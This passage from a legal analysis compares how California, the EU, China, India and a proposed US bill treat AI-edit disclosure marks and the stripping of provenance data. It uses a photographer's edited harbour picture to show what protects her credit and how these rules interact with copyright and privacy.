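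The most important change for editors is that the disclosure duty, which used to cover content that a system had "created", now also covers content the system has altered, except by a "minor modification". The Act limits that term to changing brightness, contrast or colour, sharpening, saturating, resizing, scaling, cropping, converting the file format, and removing background noise from audio.

The editor must mark the result if it extends the harbour photograph to the right or erases the photographer's name from the corner, because neither edit is on the list of exemptions. Cropping is exempt, so a user who crops the name out leaves no AI mark.

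Brightening is harder to classify. An edit with an ordinary slider is plainly a minor modification. A diffusion editor may repaint the entire picture to reach the same brightness, but the list covers results rather than methods, which favours the company. If the model also redraws the waves or the lettering on a boat, however, those edits are not changes to brightness.

Either adding or omitting the disclosure could hurt the company in a copyright case. If it omits the disclosure because its system only brightened the picture, it will have trouble arguing in that case that the same file is a new work from which nobody removed anything. If it adds the disclosure, it has to state whether its system created or altered the picture, and "altered" would weaken that argument as much as "opened" in a Content Credential would. No court seems to have considered such a record as evidence. The company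 could correctly reply that a label written to comply with a California statute does not decide a question of federal law, but a jury might still find the label persuasive.

SB 1000 does not require an editing tool to keep any mark that was on the uploaded image. A tool can fully comply while discarding the photographer's text fields, credential and watermark and writing its own name into the file. The Act therefore guarantees part of the substitution problem, since it requires the tool's name but not the photographer's.

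### Checking the mark, and the penalty for leaving it out

Each company must also offer a free tool that lets people check whether its system made or altered a picture, or direct them to a suitable tool run by someone else. The tool must report any system provenance data it finds, meaning information about the device, the software or the content's authenticity that nobody could reasonably link to a particular user. It must not report personal information unless the user it concerns has expressly agreed to include it, after being warned that it cannot be removed from copies already in circulation.

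A photographer's name is normally personal information. If her credit survived the edit, the checking tool might have to hide it, because she added it with other software and never agreed to anything with the editing company. She could reasonably argue that the credit is not personal information. The Act borrows its definition from California's consumer privacy statute, which excludes information that a person has lawfully made available to the general public, and a credit on a published photograph seems to fit that exclusion. An agency's name does not raise this problem, since the privacy statute protects people and households.

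Many photo apps run on a model licensed from a larger company (the licensor). Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new procedure for licensees. If the licensor discovers that an identifiable licensee has changed the model so that it no longer complies, the licensor has 72 hours from the discovery to end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. The licensor does not have to monitor its licensees, so a photographer who notices an app leaving out the mark might do well to tell the licensor.

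The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that left out the disclosure for a year would owe $1,825,000 if a court counted one violation per day. That could ruin a small developer but would matter little to Google. Only the state's Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for the penalty, so the photographer cannot enforce the Act herself. But unlike section 1202, the disclosure duty applies regardless of what the company knew or intended.

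SB 1000 also dropped a duty to offer users a visible label, which had applied for about two months. Becker's reason was that visible labels encourage people to assume any picture without one is authentic.

### What large platforms must keep

California's rule against stripping marks applies to platforms and starts on 1 January 2027. It covers social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and stand-alone search engines that had more than two million unique monthly users in the preceding 12 months. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) requires them to detect provenance data, show users whether a picture carries any, and let them inspect the system provenance data. It also forbids them to "knowingly strip" system provenance data or a digital signature from content that people upload, distribute or download, as far as technically feasible.

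The word "knowingly" applies only to the stripping. A platform whose engineers know that its software discards credentials would probably break this rule even if it knew of no infringement, although it might argue that the rule requires knowledge of the particular file. A social network that admitted in 2027 to routinely stripping Content Credentials would be in a much worse position than Shutterstock was under section 1202.

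Few marks survived in the September 2026 audit, so many platforms will probably have to change their practices. The duty covers only data that complies with or is compatible with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, which suits C2PA credentials better than a company's private watermark.

The platform has to keep the list of edits and the software name in the harbour photograph's credential, because they are system provenance data, but not the photographer's name, because it identifies a particular person. Under AB 2713, the duties to detect and display data also do not require a platform to maintain or show personal information. A platform could tell visitors that the picture has a recorded history, show that it was edited in a photo program, and delete the photographer's name.

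She may be able to get around this by signing the credential with a certificate in her own name. The ban on stripping also covers digital signatures, which the Act defines as methods that identify "the user or entity" vouching for the signed information. The exemption for personal information applies only to the duties to detect and display, which are in a separate subdivision from the ban. A platform therefore could not knowingly remove her signature, and her identity would probably stay with it. Few photographers sign this way. The platform might also keep the signature but drop individual statements, because the C2PA format allows a later signer to delete statements from an earlier credential and record the deletion.

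The official summaries are less precise than the legal text. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists "Prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark" among the new protections. If that line refers to AB 2713, it is much too broad, because the ban does not cover a user who erases a watermark at home, or a website that sells watermark removal, unless the site is also a large platform.

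The Act is less clear about whether it covers an AI editor inside a social network. If someone applies the network's own AI filter to the photographer's signed picture after it has been uploaded, the network could argue that it left the upload untouched and made a new file, much as an editing company would argue under section 1202. A prosecutor could answer that the new file is a download of uploaded content without its signature.

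Copyright owners influenced one part of the law. AB 853 had let platforms meet the inspection duty by letting people download the picture together with its data. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026) reports that owners privately worried about piracy. The new version lets platforms offer the data alone, in a format that people cannot easily attach to another picture.

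Camera makers must, by default, embed a hidden disclosure in photographs taken on devices first produced for sale in California in 2028 or later. More photographs will then carry a signed record from the moment of capture, so AI editors could remove provenance information from more images.

### The European Union's exception for standard editing

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system to give the system's output a machine-readable mark and ensure the output is detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The provider is broadly the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking account of its cost and the state of the art.

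The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, changed the timetable slightly. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), systems new to the market from 2 August had to comply immediately, while older ones had until 2 December. That grace period has ended, so the duty now applies to established editors as well as new ones. The Omnibus's longer postponements, to 2027 and 2028, apply to high-risk systems, not image marking.

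Article 50(2) does not apply to the extent that a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the input or its meaning. This exception keeps ordinary photo software from having to mark every retouched photo as AI-made. Unlike California's list, it has no fixed boundaries, and its scope depends largely on what counts as a substantial alteration.

Brightening the harbour would very likely be exempt. Adding a strip of invented coastline probably would not, because the picture would then misrepresent the place. Erasing the name in the corner changes a tiny area and leaves the scene as it was, so a provider could plausibly call it standard editing and add no mark, even though it may harm the photographer more than the other two edits. A credit is arguably part of the picture's meaning, but "semantics" more naturally refers to what the image depicts.

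| Edit to the harbour photograph | California: must the editor mark it? | EU: must the editor mark it? |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten with a slider | No | No |
| Brighten by repainting the whole picture | Unclear | Probably not |
| Add invented coastline | Yes | Probably |
| Crop off the name | No | No |
| Erase the name and fill in the water | Yes | Arguably not |

In the California State Senate release *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), three academics who chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice described California's and the EU's marking rules as aligned. That seems fair for fully generated pictures. For edited photographs, the exceptions differ, so a company that wants one policy for both markets would have to mark more than EU law requires.

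The European Commission published the final code of practice on 10 June 2026. Munch (2026) notes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that the code is voluntary and that independent experts drew it up. Jones Day (2026) expects in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* that it will become an important reference point for showing compliance. An editor that follows the code should find it easier to satisfy regulators, while one that does not will have to justify its own method.

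Article 50 of the EU AI Act contains no general ban on removing marks, so a user who strips one at home does not breach it. Providers that fail to mark their output face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. A photographer can complain to a national authority about a breach, but the Act does not entitle her to damages. Protection for her credit still depends on the EU's copyright directive.

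### China's ban on removal tools

China went further in banning removal. Four government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued labelling measures in March 2025 that took effect on 1 September. AI services must record the content's AI origin, the provider's name or code and a reference number in a hidden label in the file's metadata. In many cases, services that generate or significantly alter content must also add a visible label. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and show users a notice when they find a label or other evidence suggesting that AI made the content.

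Article 10 forbids any organisation or individual to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide these labels, or to provide tools or services for others to do so. Section 1202 has no rule against providing such tools or services. In China, the operators of a site that advertised the removal of AI labels would breach Article 10 by offering that service.

The measures leave "maliciously" undefined. The word suggests a bad purpose, so it probably excludes an editor that drops a label only because the model repainted the picture or nobody copied the metadata. The rule does not require copyright infringement, though, so a person who removed the label to pass off an AI picture as a news photograph could break it without copying anyone's work. The measures set no fines and leave punishment to existing laws.

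Even this ban covers only the labels that the measures prescribe. It would not apply to a site that erased the harbour photographer's name but left AI labels alone. The photographer would have to turn to China's copyright law, which prohibits the intentional deletion of rights management information unless technical reasons make it unavoidable. An editing company would surely rely on that exception, and its argument would be stronger for invisible watermarks than for text fields.

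India took a similar approach in February 2026, when it amended its rules for online intermediaries. Services that let people create or modify synthetic media must label it and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. They may not let users remove or suppress the label or the metadata. The rules do not cover routine good-faith editing that does not materially change a picture's meaning. A service that ignores the rules risks losing its legal protection from liability for what its users post.

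### A federal bill that would cover the photographer's own data

No U.S. federal statute does what California's Act does. The COPIED Act, a Senate bill, would come closer to addressing the photographer's concerns than any law in force, because its definition of provenance information covers the origin and history of any digital content, including work people make without AI.

The bill would require makers of AI tools to let users attach provenance information and to take reasonable steps to make it hard to remove. It would prohibit anyone from knowingly removing or tampering with that information to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. Large platforms would face a stricter ban, with an exception for security research. The bill would also restrict the use of works that carry provenance information to train AI or generate synthetic content without the owner's consent. The Federal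 Trade Commission and state attorneys general could enforce the bill, and owners could bring some claims themselves.

For the harbour picture, the bill's most useful change would be to require a link to deception instead of a link to infringement. A user who had a licence to print the photograph but erased the photographer's name and sold it as his own work might escape section 1202, since he infringed nothing, but he could fall under this bill. An editing tool that lost her credential as a side effect would probably be safe, because it would not be removing the data to deceive anyone. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

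| Rule | What mark | Whose duty | Add or keep | Mental element | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AI companies (in force) | Hidden record of the company, system, time and type of edit | Makers of publicly accessible generative AI | Add | None | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
| California, platforms (from January 2027) | System provenance data and digital signatures in standard formats | Platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Keep | Knowing that they strip it | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
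| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) (in force) | Machine-readable sign of AI generation or manipulation | Providers of AI systems | Add | None | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| China, labelling duty (in force) | Hidden label, often a visible one too | AI services and platforms | Add | None | Under other laws |
| China, Article 10 (in force) | The same labels | Everyone, including sellers of removal tools | Keep | Malice | Under other laws |
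| India (in force) | Label, metadata and identifier | Services that make or modify synthetic media | Add and keep | None stated | Possible loss of protection for users' posts |
| COPIED Act (bill) | Origin and history of any content | AI tools, platforms and the public | Both | For the public, knowledge and a link to deception | Federal and state enforcement, some private suits |

### What these marks can do for a photographer

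An AI editor could follow every provenance rule now in force and return the harbour picture without the photographer's name. The rules in California, the EU, China and India require or protect information about the AI system, while protection for her name still depends on copyright law.

The new marks could nevertheless help her prove a copyright claim. Victor Elias could not trace the unauthorised copies of his photographs, but a pirated harbour picture that still carried the disclosure California requires would show the editing company, the system, the time of the edit and a unique reference. If the company keeps logs, it could use the reference to help find the record of what the uploaded file contained.

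A company that has built software to write the required disclosure into every output as a standard record can hardly argue that it was technically unable to copy two more text fields.

The marks can also work against her. The Assembly committee's analysis of AB 2713 describes how someone can put a genuine picture through an AI system that changes nothing except to add an AI watermark. A rival or a thief could do this to the harbour photograph and then cite the watermark as proof that she never took it. California's exemption for minor modifications means companies don't have to mark such a file, but it does not forbid them to. The new field for "created" or "altered" might help if the system fills it in correctly. Otherwise she would need her original file, preferably with a signed record from the camera.

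### The privacy objection

WITNESS, a human-rights group that trains people to film abuses, has argued for years that provenance systems should record how a picture was made but not who made it. A name, time and location in a file can lead police or soldiers to the photographer. The group has also warned that if audiences come to expect provenance data, they may disbelieve people who leave it out for their own safety.

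A law that required platforms to keep all metadata would help the harbour photographer but endanger someone who photographed a protest from a window. The Assembly committee notes that a photograph's metadata can include the precise place where someone took it, along with the time and the camera. Even without a name, these details might identify the photographer if only one person was standing at that window during the protest.

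In the 2023–24 session, California's legislators considered AB 1791. According to the bill text on LegiPlex, it would have required social media platforms to redact personal provenance data from uploads and forbidden them to redact system provenance data, with some exceptions to each rule. A platform would have had to delete a photographer's credit, for example, unless an exception applied. The current Act lets platforms keep personal information but does not require them to.

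The Act also forbids AI companies to collect or keep more personal information than it strictly requires from people who use the checking tool or from the pictures they submit. Another clause forbids companies to require personal information beyond that minimum as a condition of using the AI system itself. Read literally, this clause could stop a company from requiring a name before someone uses its image editor. That would protect the protester, but the unique identifier in a pirated harbour picture might then lead the photographer only to an anonymous session.

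The clause protecting digital signatures might preserve the photographer's signed name, but it would also preserve the signature of a witness who had not realised that her camera or app signed pictures in her name. That signature could identify her without her knowledge. The practical safeguard is for devices to sign with a certificate that does not identify the owner unless she chooses otherwise, but the law does not clearly require that for signatures.

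EU law poses less of a privacy problem, since Article 50(2) requires only a mark showing that AI generated or manipulated the picture, which a provider can add without identifying anyone. Data protection law also applies to any names a company does include. China's system carries a greater risk because its rules on synthetic media require services to verify users' real identities. A reference number in a file could therefore allow the authorities to trace a satirical picture to its maker.

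The privacy objection is a good reason not to force people to attach their names, but a much weaker reason to delete a name that a photographer attached on purpose. Software can often tell which information was added on purpose, because a person usually has to type in a creator's name and copyright notice or set the camera to add them, while a phone may record the location without its owner thinking about it. A rule could require services to keep the creator, credit and copyright fields by default, drop the location, and let uploaders remove their own names. None of the laws in force requires this, but they don't prevent editing companies from doing it voluntarily.
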